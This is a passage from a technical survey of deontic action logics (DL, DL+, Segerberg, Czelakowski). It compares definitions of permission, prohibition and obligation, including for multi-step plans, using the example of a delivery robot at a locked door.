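A definition that captures the advance ban has to cover the whole action, not just its results in one state. An action can be defined as generally forbidden if it contains at least one pair of states and none of its pairs belongs to R. Using a resident's card is then generally forbidden, even while the robot has no such card, but using its own card is not. This notion is rather blunt, because an action that is lawful in even one emergency is not generally forbidden. It can still be used alongside the F of DL+, which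 concerns an action's results in a single state. A lawgiver who fears that someone will develop the technique can also prohibit the research that would lead to it, which people can already carry out.

### When the robot finds the card

In DL+, using the resident's card is neither permitted nor forbidden in w0. It is forbidden in v0, where the robot has picked up the card, even though no rule has changed. A status that depends on what is lying in the corridor may seem too unstable to be a matter of law, and a robot that saw no prohibition in w0 might pick up the card expecting to be allowed to use it.

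DL avoids this particular change because the action is forbidden in both states. However, DL has the more awkward change with the robot's own card. Using that card is forbidden in w0 and becomes permitted when the robot fetches it, again without any change in the rules.

Any definition that considers only an action's present results leads to at least one of the two changes. While the robot has neither card, using either one has no results, so the definition must give both actions the same status. Once the robot has both cards, using its own is permitted and using the resident's is forbidden, so the status of at least one action must have changed.

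Some of these changes are worse than others. With ∀-permission and ∃-prohibition, using the resident's card is permitted until the robot has it and forbidden from then on, so the robot could fetch the card because using it is permitted, only to lose that permission once it has the card. With ∀ for both notions, each action starts out both permitted and forbidden, then loses one of those statuses. In DL, the robot lifts a prohibition that nobody imposed when it fetches its own card. In DL+, an action gains a status when it gains a first possible result, without losing an earlier one. Instability is therefore a poor reason for preferring DL.

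The worry about the robot that picks up the card expecting to use it is more serious, but it concerns how the robot plans. An action that is neither permitted nor forbidden in w0 may be forbidden in v0, so a robot considering using a card later has to check the action's status in the state where it would use it. The same is true in DL, where a robot that took "forbidden" in w0 as final would never fetch its own card.

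### Does "forbidden" imply "can"?

Kant's Principle takes its name from the ethical principle that ought implies can. Kulicki and Trypuz give a related formal principle, ¬O(0), which means that the impossible action, 0, is not obligatory. It is one of three axioms they list for obligation as a separate notion. The others are that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and that if two actions are obligatory, so is doing both at once. Together the axioms rule out two obligations that an agent cannot meet at the same time, because doing both would be the impossible action.

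Some of the logics above need such an axiom. Suppose the building's managers order every robot at a locked door to use a key card at once. By Meyer's definitions, using the missing card is then obligatory, because doing anything else is a violation, and also forbidden, because it has no result. Kulicki and Trypuz discuss a definition for Segerberg's operators on which an action is obligatory if it is permitted and everything else is forbidden. On that definition, the impossible action is also obligatory when no outcome is legal. In DL and DL+ an obligatory action must have a lawful result, so nothing is obligatory for this robot.

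The principle that ought implies can does not automatically extend from obligations to prohibitions, so defending the gap with it requires further argument. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, remarks that prohibitions as well as obligations often depend on agents' abilities, and he investigates ten interpretations of "ought implies can". But on the usual view, to forbid an action is to oblige the agent to refrain from it, so the principle requires only that the agent be able to refrain. The robot without a card can easily refrain from using one, and the same is true of any action an agent cannot perform. Ought implies can therefore gives no reason to reject bans on the impossible.

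DL+ requires that the agent be able to do the forbidden thing, and so be able to break the rule. It does not satisfy the more familiar principle that the agent must be able to comply. If the robot's brakes have failed on a ramp and it can only roll into the lobby door, which is unlawful, DL+ forbids rolling on even though the robot cannot refrain from it. Von Wright's requirement of an opportunity supports the DL+ principle more directly than Kant's principle does, since it covers commands, permissions and prohibitions.

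Anyone who accepts the principle because unbreakable prohibitions guide nobody should also question another part of DL+. Suppose the robot is stuck and can only wait, and waiting is lawful. Waiting is then obligatory by the clause for O, but an obligation that the robot cannot fail to meet guides it no more than a prohibition that it cannot break. One could add the condition that an action is obligatory only if the agent could do something else. Kant's Principle would still hold, because a stricter condition on obligation cannot make an obligatory action impermissible. Without this condition, DL+ is consistent with the argument about guidance for prohibitions but not for obligations.

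Permission fits the principle least well. In ordinary speech, a woman with a driving licence but no car is permitted to drive. In DL she is forbidden to, and in DL+ she is neither permitted nor forbidden. A follower of von Wright could answer that her licence is a norm that has no occasion to apply yet, much like the ban on cloning, and that ordinary speech reports this norm rather than her present status. That answer is compatible with DL+, which assigns her no present status. It fits poorly with DL, in which the licensed driver without a car and the disqualified driver with one are both forbidden to drive.

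## Can a choice with both lawful and unlawful results be neither permitted nor forbidden?

Trying the handle may take the robot either to w2, which is lawful, or to w1, which is not. DL and DL+ permit this action because their P requires only one lawful result, but in Segerberg's *A Deontic Logic of Action* it is neither permitted nor forbidden. Segerberg's language, unlike those of DL and DL+, can also combine actions, and the combinations show why this gap is hard to avoid. If an action is permitted only when all its results are lawful, and forbidden only when all are unlawful, then any set of rules that permits one possible action and forbids another leaves some action neither permitted nor forbidden.

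### Events and ideals

Segerberg treats events as sets of possible outcomes and uses three operations to make new events from old ones. The event α ⊔ β ("α or β") contains all the outcomes of α and of β, α ⊓ β ("α and β") contains only the outcomes they share, and not-α contains every outcome that α lacks. The impossible event, 0, has no outcomes, and the universal event, 1, has them all. These operations obey the laws of Boolean algebra, like "or", "and" and "not" in sentence logic, but they apply to names of actions instead of sentences. P(α ⊔ β) is therefore a statement about one event, while Pα ∨ Pβ is about two.

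Segerberg's axioms for his ∀-permission and ∀-prohibition are:

P(α ⊔ β) ↔ Pα ∧ Pβ  
F(α ⊔ β) ↔ Fα ∧ Fβ  
α = 0 ↔ Fα ∧ Pα

The axiom for P fits a sentence like "You may have tea or coffee", which normally means that the guest may have either. According to Castro and Kulicki's *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra*, von Wright's 1951 system instead held that a choice is permitted if at least one of its options is. That rule is correct for ∃-permission, and so for the P of DL and DL+. The axiom for F is less controversial, since a sign against eating or drinking plainly bans both.

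Under these axioms, the permitted events form an ideal. An ideal of a Boolean algebra is a non-empty set of elements that contains α ⊔ β whenever it contains α and β, and contains α ⊓ β for every β whenever it contains α. The axiom for P gives the condition on ⊔ directly. It also gives the condition on ⊓, because α is the same event as α ⊔ (α ⊓ β), so if α is permitted, the axiom implies that α ⊓ β is permitted too. The forbidden events form an ideal by the same argument, and the last axiom ensures that the two ideals share only the impossible event.

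In w0 the robot has three possible outcomes, which make eight events:

| Event | Outcomes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| use the card | none | permitted and forbidden |
| wait | w0 | permitted |
| ring | w2 | permitted |
| wait or ring | w0, w2 | permitted |
| force the door | w1 | forbidden |
| try the handle | w1, w2 | neither |
| not ring | w0, w1 | neither |
| anything at all | w0, w1, w2 | neither |

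"Not ring" is neither permitted nor forbidden because the robot could fail to ring by waiting, which is lawful, or by forcing the door, which is unlawful. Trying the handle has the same possible outcomes as "ring or force the door", so they are the same event in this logic. In ordinary terms they differ, because a robot that rings or forces the door chooses which to do, but when it tries the handle the outcome depends on the latch.

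### Closure for outcomes and closure for events

In one sense, Segerberg's logic does satisfy the closure principle. No formula can express that an outcome is unclassified, so assuming that every outcome is either legal or illegal doesn't change the logic.

The same assumption has unacceptable consequences when made about events. Suppose every event is permitted or forbidden, and let α be a possible permitted event and β a possible forbidden one. Then α ⊔ β must also be permitted or forbidden.

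- If α ⊔ β is permitted, the axiom for P makes β permitted. Since β is also forbidden, β = 0, although we assumed that β was possible.
- If α ⊔ β is forbidden, the axiom for F makes α forbidden. Since α is also permitted, α = 0, although we assumed that α was possible.

No such pair can exist, so either every possible event is permitted or every possible event is forbidden. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025) call these cases "deontic heaven" and "deontic hell" in *Deontic Action Logics*. Segerberg comments that nobody needs deontic logic in either case.

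For the robot, let α be ringing and β be forcing the door, so that α ⊔ β is trying the handle. If trying the handle were permitted, forcing the door would also be permitted, and if it were forbidden, ringing would also be forbidden. The managers therefore cannot close this gap by adding a rule about trying the handle.

The proof rules out combining closure for all events with ∀-permission and ∀-prohibition. It does not count against DL, which is closed and has mixed actions. Under ∃-permission, "ring or force the door" is permitted because ringing is, and this implies nothing about whether forcing the door is permitted.

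Segerberg looked for a weaker closure principle that would survive. Exempting only the universal event hardly helps, although it is an obvious exception because "doing anything at all" need not have a status. Suppose that every other event has a status, that not everything is forbidden, and that α and β are both possible and forbidden. Since β is possible, not-β is not the universal event and must have a status. It must be permitted, because if it were forbidden, then β ⊔ not-β, the universal event, would be forbidden, and so would everything else. The event α ⊓ not-β is then a version of both a forbidden event and a permitted one, which makes it impossible. Every outcome of α is therefore an outcome of β. Exchanging α and β gives the converse, so they are the same event. Such a system can forbid at most one possible event, and by a parallel argument it can permit at most one, unless it forbids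 or permits everything. This limit rules out the robot example, where both ringing and waiting are permitted.

His remaining proposal restricts closure to basic actions, those for which the language has a simple name, so combinations of them may lack a status. This version is consistent, and Segerberg calls the resulting system the basic closed logic. Castro and Kulicki show what is wrong with it using the example of driving and smoking. If driving is permitted, then so is driving while smoking. Since driving while smoking is possible, it cannot be both permitted and forbidden. If smoking were forbidden, driving while smoking would be forbidden too, so smoking is not forbidden, and by closure it is permitted. In general, any two basic actions that can occur together must have the same status, although nobody would infer that smoking is permitted because driving is.

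The robot's case is worse because trying the handle shares w2 with ringing and w1 with forcing the door. If all three are basic actions, trying the handle must have the same status as each of the others, which is impossible because ringing is permitted and forcing the door is forbidden. The modeller can avoid this by giving simple names to "open the door by the handle" and "rouse someone by the handle" and treating "try the handle" as a choice between them. But then whether an action must have a status depends on whether the modeller gives it a simple name.

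### How many actions fall into the gap

Mixed actions are fairly common in Segerberg's logic. Areces and colleagues warn that the theorem Pα → P(α ⊓ β) might be read as "if smoking is permitted, so is smoking while killing". They reply that Pα means that α is permitted in all circumstances. This answers the paradox but makes the condition for permission very strict. If smoking is permitted and killing is forbidden, then smoking while killing is both permitted and forbidden, and hence impossible. A permitted action can therefore never be combined with a forbidden one. Since people can smoke while doing almost anything, smoking is not permitted in this sense. It is not forbidden either, unless every way of smoking is illegal. Similarly, if the robot can ring with one arm while forcing the door with the other, ringing is no longer permitted.

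In a small example from Areces and colleagues, the operations generate sixteen actions from two independent basic actions, a and b. The forbidden actions are the versions of b, and the permitted ones are the versions of not-b. Each group has four actions, including the impossible action, which belongs to both. Seven actions are therefore permitted or forbidden, and nine, including a, are neither. With three basic actions and the same kind of rule, only 31 of 256 actions are permitted or forbidden.

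A logic that classifies most actions as neither permitted nor forbidden gives an agent little guidance, at least when the actions are described generally. More specific descriptions help. "Ring without forcing the door" is permitted again, and a rulebook written in such terms could guide a two-armed robot. Cases with handles are harder, because the robot can't make its action more specific by adding "and the latch holds".

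### Friendly and hostile umpires

Segerberg held that different notions of permission, not only his own, suit different situations, and illustrated this with a game about marbles. Player 1 declares which sets of marbles are permitted, Player 2 chooses one of those sets, and an umpire draws a marble from it for Player 1. The white marbles are silver and the red ones are clay. Player 1 wants silver, but he also wants Player 2, his friend, to have as many sets to choose from as possible. If Player 2 chooses the empty set, the umpire gives Player 1 a red marble.

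Player 1's best policy depends on whether the umpire is friendly or hostile. A friendly umpire draws a white marble whenever the set contains one, so Player 1 should permit every set with at least one white marble, which is what this report calls ∃-permission. A hostile umpire draws a red marble whenever possible, so Player 1 should permit only non-empty sets that are entirely white, which is ∀-permission with the impossible action excluded.

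With w2 as a white marble and w1 as a red one, the managers should permit trying the handle if the latch always holds and withhold permission if it always gives way. A real latch gives way some fraction of the time, so a sensible policy would depend on that fraction and on how bad an uninvited entry is. Neither notion of permission takes account of these factors. Each is the right policy at one of the two extremes, and "neither permitted nor forbidden" covers everything in between.

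Segerberg concludes more broadly that one should be generous with permission if one completely trusts the people who depend on it, and strict if one completely distrusts them. In the game, however, Player 2 depends on the permission, while the right policy depends on the umpire. Segerberg's advice applies only where the same person receives the permission and determines the outcome, as when an employer lets a careful employee drive the company van. Even complete trust in the robot would give the managers no reason to let it try the handle, because the robot doesn't control the latch.

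### What becomes of obligation

Because "forbidden" and "not permitted" differ, "obligatory" can mean at least two things. Segerberg defines one obligation that holds when not-α is forbidden and another that holds when not-α is not permitted. Suppose again that the managers require a robot at a locked door to make itself known at once, so only w2 is legal.

If "α is obligatory" means that not-α is not permitted, the robot is obliged to force the door, because not forcing it could mean waiting, which is now illegal. Yet forcing the door is still forbidden. Castro and Kulicki give a similar example, in which a ban on killing makes killing gently obligatory, because "not killing gently" includes killing in other ways, which is banned.

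Defining α as obligatory when not-α is forbidden gives better results. Ringing is obligatory because every alternative outcome is illegal, and forcing the door is not obligatory. But trying the handle is also obligatory, as it was in DL and DL+.

Requiring that α also be permitted removes that result. Trying the handle is a mixed action, so it is not permitted, and ringing is the only obligation left. The gap is useful here because it prevents a risky action from counting as a duty. However, as Castro and Kulicki point out, only one action can then be obligatory at a time. An obligatory action must now contain all the legal outcomes and no others, so any two obligatory actions are the same event.

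### Closure for fully specified actions

Later logicians looked for a level between single outcomes and all events at which closure could hold. *A systematics of deontic action logics based on Boolean algebra* (Trypuz and Kulicki, 2009) sets out axioms and models for six related systems. The most useful idea in this family is to give a complete description of what an agent does by specifying, for each basic action, whether the agent does it. This requires the language to have only finitely many basic actions. Each complete description is an atom of the algebra. If driving and drinking are the only basic actions, the atoms are doing both, doing neither, driving without drinking, and drinking without driving. An atomic action in Czelakowski's sense is a single step and need not be an atom in this sense.

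The systems differ in what they require to have a status:

| Requirement added to Segerberg's logic | Consequence |
|---|---|
| none | atoms and basic actions may all fall into gaps |
| every basic action has a status | basic actions that can occur together have the same status |
| also, doing none of them has a status | every atom has a status |
| also, the agent always does at least one of them | doing none of them is impossible |
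| every atom has a status, but basic actions need not | basic actions that can occur together may differ in status |
| the same, and the agent always does at least one basic action | as above, and doing none of them is impossible |

The table follows Castro and Kulicki for the last system. Areces and colleagues describe that system as the union of the two directly above it, but the union would restore closure for basic actions and be identical to the system two rows up.

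Closure for atoms avoids the problem with driving and smoking because different atoms never overlap. Driving without smoking can be permitted and driving while smoking forbidden, and neither verdict affects the other. Driving as such is then a mixed action, neither permitted nor forbidden, which seems right for a country that bans smoking while driving.

Castro and Maibaum developed the last system in the table for reasoning about fault-tolerant software, where the permitted actions are a program's normal behaviour and the others are faults. In *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (Castro and Maibaum, 2014), each atom stands for at most one event, and a separate relation marks which events are permitted in which state. An atom therefore cannot include both permitted and unpermitted events, so permission in some cases and permission in all cases coincide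 for every possible atom. Because the marking does not depend on where an event leads, a modeller could permit the robot's own card in w0 but not the resident's, even though the robot has neither card there. DL and DL+ must give both actions the same status.

However, closure for atoms is relative to a vocabulary. Adding a basic action splits every atom in two, according to whether the agent also performs the new action. If the robot's vocabulary gains an action for blocking the corridor, the old atom "ring and do nothing else" leaves open whether the robot blocks the corridor, and the version in which it does may be illegal. Castro and Maibaum note that new actions can falsify formulas that were valid before, but they prove that, for any formula, one can calculate how many actions to consider to establish its validity in every vocabulary. Their proof method also needs only polynomial memory,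 which compares well with most dynamic logics that have Boolean operations on actions.

Closure for atoms does not remove mixed actions from the robot's choices. If each atom stands for at most one event, "try the handle" cannot be an atom, since it may end in w1 or in w2. Castro and Maibaum allow for actions by the environment, so the modeller can add "the latch gives way" as another basic action. Trying the handle while the latch gives way is then forbidden, and trying it while the latch holds is permitted. Both atoms have a status, but the robot can choose neither of them. An inspector can tell afterwards whether the robot broke a rule, but the robot still faces a mixed action when it decides whether to try the handle.

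Jerzy Kalinowski, whose three-valued tables were discussed earlier, made a similar distinction in ethics. According to Kulicki and Trypuz's *Doing the right things*, he held that an individual act is always good or bad, while a type of action can also be neutral, meaning good in some circumstances and bad in others. In their reconstruction, a type with both legal and illegal outcomes is neutral. Kalinowski nevertheless classed neutral actions as permitted, so he and Segerberg could agree about every outcome of trying the handle and still disagree about whether trying it is permitted.

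### Closure without classical logic

All these systems use classical logic for their formulas, so "a is forbidden or permitted", F(a) ∨ P(a), is equivalent to "if a is not forbidden, it is permitted", ¬F(a) → P(a). Areces and colleagues separate the two statements. They use one algebra for actions and another for formulas, with P and F as functions from the first to the second, so they can replace either algebra without changing the rest of the system.

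Their replacement is a Heyting algebra, which does for intuitionistic logic what Boolean algebra does for classical logic. Intuitionistic logic ties truth to proof or evidence. Asserting "p or q" requires evidence for p or evidence for q, so p ∨ ¬p can fail, and ¬¬p does not imply p. The examples need only three values: ⊥ (false), ½ and ⊤ (true). One can think of ½ as the value of a statement whose evidence exists but has not yet arrived. The negation of such a statement is ⊥, because ¬p requires that evidence for p never arrive. "Or" takes the higher of two values and "and" the lower. The implication p → q is ⊤ if the value of q is at least as high as that of p, and otherwise it has the value of q.

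In the example from Areces and colleagues, F(a) and P(a) both have the value ½. Then ¬F(a) is ⊥, so the conditional form of closure, ¬F(a) → P(a), holds with value ⊤. The disjunctive form, F(a) ∨ P(a), does not hold because its value is only ½.

This example also leaves open whether a is impossible, because Segerberg's last axiom gives "a is impossible" the same value as "a is permitted and forbidden", which here is ½. A variant avoids this by setting P(a) to ⊥ and keeping F(a) at ½, as when nothing permits an action and an inspector has not yet found the ban on it in the files.

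| Example | F(a) | P(a) | F(a) ∨ P(a) | ¬F(a) → P(a) | ¬P(a) → F(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areces and colleagues | ½ | ½ | ½ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| variant | ½ | ⊥ | ½ | ⊤ | ½ |

The variant also distinguishes the two legal maxims that are equivalent in classical logic. "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted" holds for a, but "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" does not. Areces and colleagues treat these maxims as alternative wordings of one principle, although the two are not equivalent in their intuitionistic setting.

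In the other example, the premises are that John is forbidden to drive if he has no driving licence, and that he is not forbidden to drive. Classically it follows that he has a licence, which seems too much to conclude from the absence of a ban. In the intuitionistic model, "John has a licence" has the value ½ and "John is forbidden to drive" has the value ⊥. Both premises then have the value ⊤ but the conclusion does not, so the inference is invalid in this model.

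In a revised version of *Deontic Action Logics*, Areces and colleagues motivate this by suggesting that John may be driving without a licence to save a life. Intuitionistic logic does not allow for that case, because the premises still imply that it is false that John has no licence. Only the last step fails, from "it is false that he has none" to "he has one". Adding that John has no licence contradicts the premises in either logic. To accommodate the emergency, one has to change the rule so that it admits exceptions. The example works better as a point about evidence, since a police officer who learns that John is not forbidden to drive has not thereby seen his licence.

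Areces and colleagues also try a Heyting algebra for actions, in which an action requires a plan for carrying it out. α ⊔ not-α then need not be the universal action, because a robot may have neither a plan for α nor a way to show that α is unachievable. They suggest using both changes together for robots that have unreliable sensors and may be unable to tell whether there is a doorway ahead or whether they are forbidden to go through it.

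Even so, closure fails for events, because permitted and forbidden events still form ideals that share only the impossible event. Suppose ringing is permitted, forcing the door is forbidden, and both are possible. If trying the handle were forbidden, ringing would also be forbidden, which is a contradiction, so trying the handle is not forbidden. It is then permitted by the conditional form of closure, so forcing the door is permitted too, which is again a contradiction. Every step is valid in intuitionistic logic.

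## What is the status of a plan made of several steps?

The robot at the locked door has a parcel to deliver inside, which takes more than one step. Let w4 be the state in which the robot is inside. Entering leads to w4 from w2, where someone who knows the robot is there lets it in, and from w1, where the robot has opened the door uninvited. The transition from w2 is lawful and the one from w1 is not. In w0 the door is locked, so entering has no possible result.

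DL and DL+ cannot assign a status to "ring, then enter", because their formulas cover only single steps. In his 2018 paper, Czelakowski applies O, P and F to finite sequences of atomic actions and to compound actions, which are sets of such sequences. For example, the compound action "get in" might contain the sequences "ring, then enter" and "force the door, then enter".

### Lawful paths

A sequence is permitted in a state u if the agent can complete it from u using only lawful steps. A compound action is permitted if at least one of its sequences is. "Ring, then enter" is permitted in w0 because the path from w0 through w2 to w4 is lawful. "Get in" is therefore permitted too, although its other sequence begins with forcing the door.

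Let x be a non-empty sequence and let xa be the same sequence followed by one more step, a. Then P(xa) → P(x) is a theorem, because any lawful path for xa passes through a state in which x is complete, and the path up to that state is a lawful path for x. The corresponding claim about the last step, P(xa) → P(a), is not a theorem, because "ring, then enter" is permitted in w0 but entering is not.

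The theorem requires x to be non-empty because the model specifies separately whether the agent may stay where it is. For example, if the managers require a robot at the door to make itself known at once, it is permitted to ring but not to do nothing.

It is tempting to look for a simple rule that gives the status of a sequence from the statuses of its steps. Kulicki and Trypuz mention two candidates. In a logic for contracts by Prisacariu and Schneider, a sequence is forbidden only if both of its steps are:

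F(α;β) → F(α) ∧ F(β)

The alternative requires only one forbidden step:

F(α;β) → F(α) ∨ F(β)

Neither law holds in Czelakowski's models if all the formulas describe the same starting state. Suppose the building allows a robot to ring once but not twice. Ringing is permitted in w0, yet "ring, then ring" is forbidden, so a forbidden sequence need not contain a step that is forbidden at the start. The status of the second step after the first is what matters, and Czelakowski points out that his language cannot express this. P(xa) is a separate formula, and no axiom builds it up from P(x) and P(a).

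His definition also requires only one lawful path, even when the agent cannot choose the path. For example, "try the handle, then greet the person at the door" is permitted because the robot can do both lawfully if the rattling brings somebody. But if the latch gives way, the robot has opened the door uninvited and has nobody to greet. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023), which deals with abilities, not norms, uses a much stricter condition for joining two plans. The second must be executable at every state that the first can reach, or the combination is the empty set of plans. A building manager who wanted permission to guarantee a lawful outcome would need a similar condition, with "lawfully executable" in place of "executable".

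### Can the steps be innocent and the sequence wrong?

For Czelakowski, a sequence is lawful exactly when each step along some path is lawful. Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren reject this kind of reduction in *Normative Properties of Sequential Actions*, in Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues' *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023). They observe that the law commonly forbids drinking and then driving, but not driving and then drinking. They also borrow a case in which a father, Kwame, may give each of his twin daughters between £0 and £10 in pocket money. He gives one £1 and the other £10. Each payment is acceptable by itself, but the two together are not.

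A defender of Czelakowski can handle both cases by putting more information into the states. Driving is unlawful in the state after drinking, which differs from the sober one. The state after the first payment can include how much Kwame paid, so that a very different second payment is an unlawful step. This works, but the modeller has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter.

Ju and Nygren instead attach legality to whole paths, given the path that came before. A path can then be legal even if its beginning is not. Suppose the building's rules let a robot open the door uninvited only if it reports to the desk straight afterwards. One could say that "open, then report" is permitted and "open" alone is forbidden, which P(xa) → P(x) rules out. Czelakowski would have to call the opening lawful and, if the robot fails to report, blame it for what it does next. For most purposes the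 two descriptions seem equally good.

Their third example fits neither logic, because Czelakowski's sequences and Ju and Nygren's paths are all finite. In the example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. She can take any one piece, or any finite number of them, without harm.

### Obligation as reaching a goal

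In DL, an action is obligatory when all other ways of leaving the state are blocked. For sequences, Czelakowski instead borrows an idea from automata theory and adds a task to the model. A task consists of a set I of initial states and a set F of final states (distinct from the operator F). For baking bread, I describes the ingredients and the oven, and F the kinds of loaf to be baked. A sequence is obligatory in u if u is an initial state and a lawful path for the sequence leads from u to a final state. A compound action is obligatory if at least one of its sequences is.

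For the delivery, let w0 be the only initial state and w4 the only final one. "Ring, then enter" is then obligatory in w0, and so is "get in". Ringing alone is not obligatory, because it ends in w2, which is not final. So O(xa) → O(x) fails, although the corresponding inference for permission holds. Similarly, an automaton that accepts a word need not accept the first part of that word.

Kant's Principle still holds, because a lawful path to a final state is a lawful path. But this notion of obligation is weak in three ways.

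Under Czelakowski's definition, an obligatory plan doesn't rule out any alternative. The robot may wait in w0 for as long as it likes, so it can fail to deliver the parcel without doing anything forbidden. The definition also makes too many plans obligatory, including "wait, then ring, then enter" and the same sequence with a thousand waits in front. Czelakowski discusses a student who must pass a calculus exam and can study the topics in many orders. He calls it absurd to say that every order is obligatory, and says that only the one the student selects is. But his definition makes every lawful order that ends in a pass obligatory, because nothing in the model records the student's selection. As a remedy, he suggests ranking the sequences and counting only the most preferred as obligatory. That would remove the sequence with a thousand waits, but equally good routes would all still be obligatory.

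The most serious weakness is that the obligation disappears once the robot has begun. Sequences are obligatory only in initial states, and w2 is not one, so after ringing, the robot has no obligation to go in. The modeller can add w2 to the initial states or, following another of Czelakowski's suggestions, split the task into subtasks so that the final states of one are initial states of the next.

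It is therefore better to read "obligatory" here as "a lawful way to complete the task". That reading makes another odd theorem harmless, the equivalence of O(A ∪ B) and O(A) ∨ O(B), by which an obligatory action stays obligatory when "force the door, then enter" is added as an alternative. Deontic logicians call this Ross's paradox, after an example in which the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Czelakowski replies that his formula does not describe an agent doing two things in parallel. This hardly answers the usual objection that a person told to post the letter or burn it would think burning it was enough.

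Czelakowski's tasks do have one clear advantage, which is that they require no account of what it is not to do a sequence of actions. Meyer needs such an account because he defines "α is obligatory" as "not doing α is forbidden". Kulicki and Trypuz list several. One counts every sequence other than α as not doing α, which includes far more than the real alternatives and makes the logic undecidable. Another negates each step, so that failing to ring and enter means not ringing and then not entering, which leaves out the case where the robot rings and walks away. In Meyer's own account, the agent either omits the first step or does it and omits the rest.

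His axioms also imply that if "get in" is obligatory and one of its two sequences is not permitted, the other is obligatory. Trypuz and Kulicki (2011), in *A Norm-Giver Meets Deontic Action Logic*, obtain the same result for a driver at a junction whose sign requires a turn to the left or right. When an accident blocks the road to the left, turning right becomes obligatory. Their logic builds on Segerberg's, so the impossible left turn is both permitted and forbidden, but it can't be obligatory.

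### How closure returns, and the price

Czelakowski calls a sequence forbidden whenever it is not permitted, and a compound action forbidden when all its sequences are forbidden. If a compound action is not forbidden, then at least one of its sequences is permitted. This makes the compound action permitted too, so closure holds for every action in the language.

The drawback is that a plan which cannot be completed is forbidden. "Ring, then use the card" is forbidden in w0, even though ringing is lawful and the robot without a card cannot break any rule by trying to continue. Czelakowski accepts the same verdict for the man who cannot complete any version of his morning routine.

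As in DL, no formula can distinguish such a plan from one that breaks a rule, because unlawful results make no difference to O, P or F. Czelakowski proves a related and stronger result, that a single model in which each atomic action has exactly one result in each state validates the same inferences as all the models together.

Compound actions with infinitely many sequences cause a separate difficulty. "Ring until admitted", for example, contains "ring, then enter", "ring twice, then enter" and so on without end. If none of these sequences is permitted, the compound action is not permitted either. But deriving that conclusion would take infinitely many premises, one for each sequence, because any sequence left out might be permitted. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so Czelakowski restricts his axioms to finite compound actions, for which he proves completeness.

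### Eight combinations

Czelakowski's definitions use "some sequence" for obligation and permission and "every sequence" for prohibition. He notes that either "some" or "every" could be used for each of the three, which gives eight combinations, and he works out only some of them. The rest follow from two facts about sequences: a sequence is forbidden exactly when it is not permitted, and every obligatory sequence is permitted.

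"Get in" and the empty compound action, ∅, are enough as test cases. "Get in" has one obligatory sequence and one forbidden sequence. ∅ has no sequences, so any claim that some of its sequences have a property is false, and any claim that all of them do is true.

| Obligation | Permission | Prohibition | Closure (¬F → P) | Kant's Principle (O → P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ | ∃ | ∀ | holds | holds |
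| ∀ | ∀ | ∃ | holds | holds |
| ∃ | ∀ | ∃ | holds | fails for "get in" |
| ∀ | ∃ | ∀ | holds | fails only for ∅ |
| ∃ | ∀ | ∀ | fails for "get in" | fails for "get in" |
| ∀ | ∀ | ∀ | fails for "get in" | holds |
| ∃ | ∃ | ∃ | fails only for ∅ | holds |
| ∀ | ∃ | ∃ | fails only for ∅ | fails only for ∅ |

Closure depends only on the permission and prohibition columns. As with single actions, it holds when one column uses ∃ and the other uses ∀. Kant's Principle depends only on the obligation and permission columns, and it holds when both use the same quantifier. Only the first two rows satisfy both principles.

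One of the less important failures is a case Czelakowski cites, ∀-obligation with ∃-permission, where Kant's Principle fails only because ∅ is vacuously obligatory and not permitted. If every sequence in a non-empty action is obligatory, then every one is permitted, and so at least one is. If ∅ were left out of the language, both principles could be kept in the fourth row as well.

He describes the third row as "a good alternative", but it wrongly makes "get in" both obligatory and forbidden for the robot, even though the robot has a lawful way to get in. "Get in" is obligatory because ringing and entering completes the task, and forbidden because forcing the door is unlawful.

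Leaving out ∅ would also make closure hold in the last two rows, but it would not ensure consistency. If permission and prohibition both use ∃, "get in" is both permitted and forbidden.

### A plan that breaks off

Czelakowski does not develop his framework without closure in the 2018 paper. The extension of DL+ that follows is derived from the clauses for single steps, which allow more than one version.

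Call a run of a sequence any way of carrying out its steps in order until the sequence is finished or the next step has no possible result. A sequence is permitted, as before, if some finished run is lawful throughout. For prohibition there are at least two candidates:

- Finished runs: the sequence has at least one finished run, and every finished run contains an unlawful step.
- All runs: every run, finished or not, contains an unlawful step.

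Both versions agree with DL+ on one-step sequences. Using the missing card has only one run, which ends before any step is taken and so contains no unlawful step, so neither version forbids it. In the table, "shut the door" leads from w1 back to w0 and has no result where the door is already shut.

| Sequence from w0 | Runs | 2018 definition | Finished runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring, then enter | lawful, finished | permitted | permitted | permitted |
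| ring, then use the card | lawful, breaks off | forbidden | neither | neither |
| force the door, then use the card | unlawful, breaks off | forbidden | neither | forbidden |
| try the handle, then shut the door | unlawful and finished, or lawful and breaks off | forbidden | forbidden | neither |

Both versions leave "ring, then use the card" neither permitted nor forbidden, which matches the verdict on the card alone. They differ on the last two rows. If only finished runs count, forcing the door is forbidden but forcing the door and then using a missing card is not, so the robot could escape a prohibition by adding an impossible step to its plan. Counting all runs prevents this, because adding steps to a run cannot remove an unlawful step it already contains. F(x) → F(xa) then holds for every non-empty x.

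The drawback of the version with all runs is that it does not forbid "try the handle, then shut the door". One might well want to forbid that plan, since the robot can finish it only by opening the door uninvited. But forbidding whatever either version forbids would reopen the loophole. The plan would be forbidden, but adding "then use the card" would lift the prohibition, because no run could finish and one would break off lawfully. On balance the version with all runs seems better, because a robot that begins a plan needs to know about the violations it will commit on the way.

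With gaps at the level of sequences, none of the eight combinations can restore closure, because a compound action that contains only "ring, then use the card" has the same status as that sequence, whether one asks about some of its sequences or all of them. Suppose a larger compound action, "open the door", contains just "force the door" and "use the card". The only way the robot can open the door in w0 is unlawful, but not every sequence in the action is forbidden, so ∀-prohibition leaves the action in the gap. Calling it forbidden would require ignoring sequences that the agent cannot carry out.

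*Completely and partially executable sequences of actions in deontic context* (Kulicki and Trypuz, 2015) also bases the norms for sequences on norms for single steps, and it includes a formal study of multi-step actions whose execution has failed. Someone who reviews a failed delivery needs such an analysis. A robot that rang and then found it had no card did nothing wrong, but one that forced the door and then found it had no card did. The 2018 definition puts both plans in the same class.

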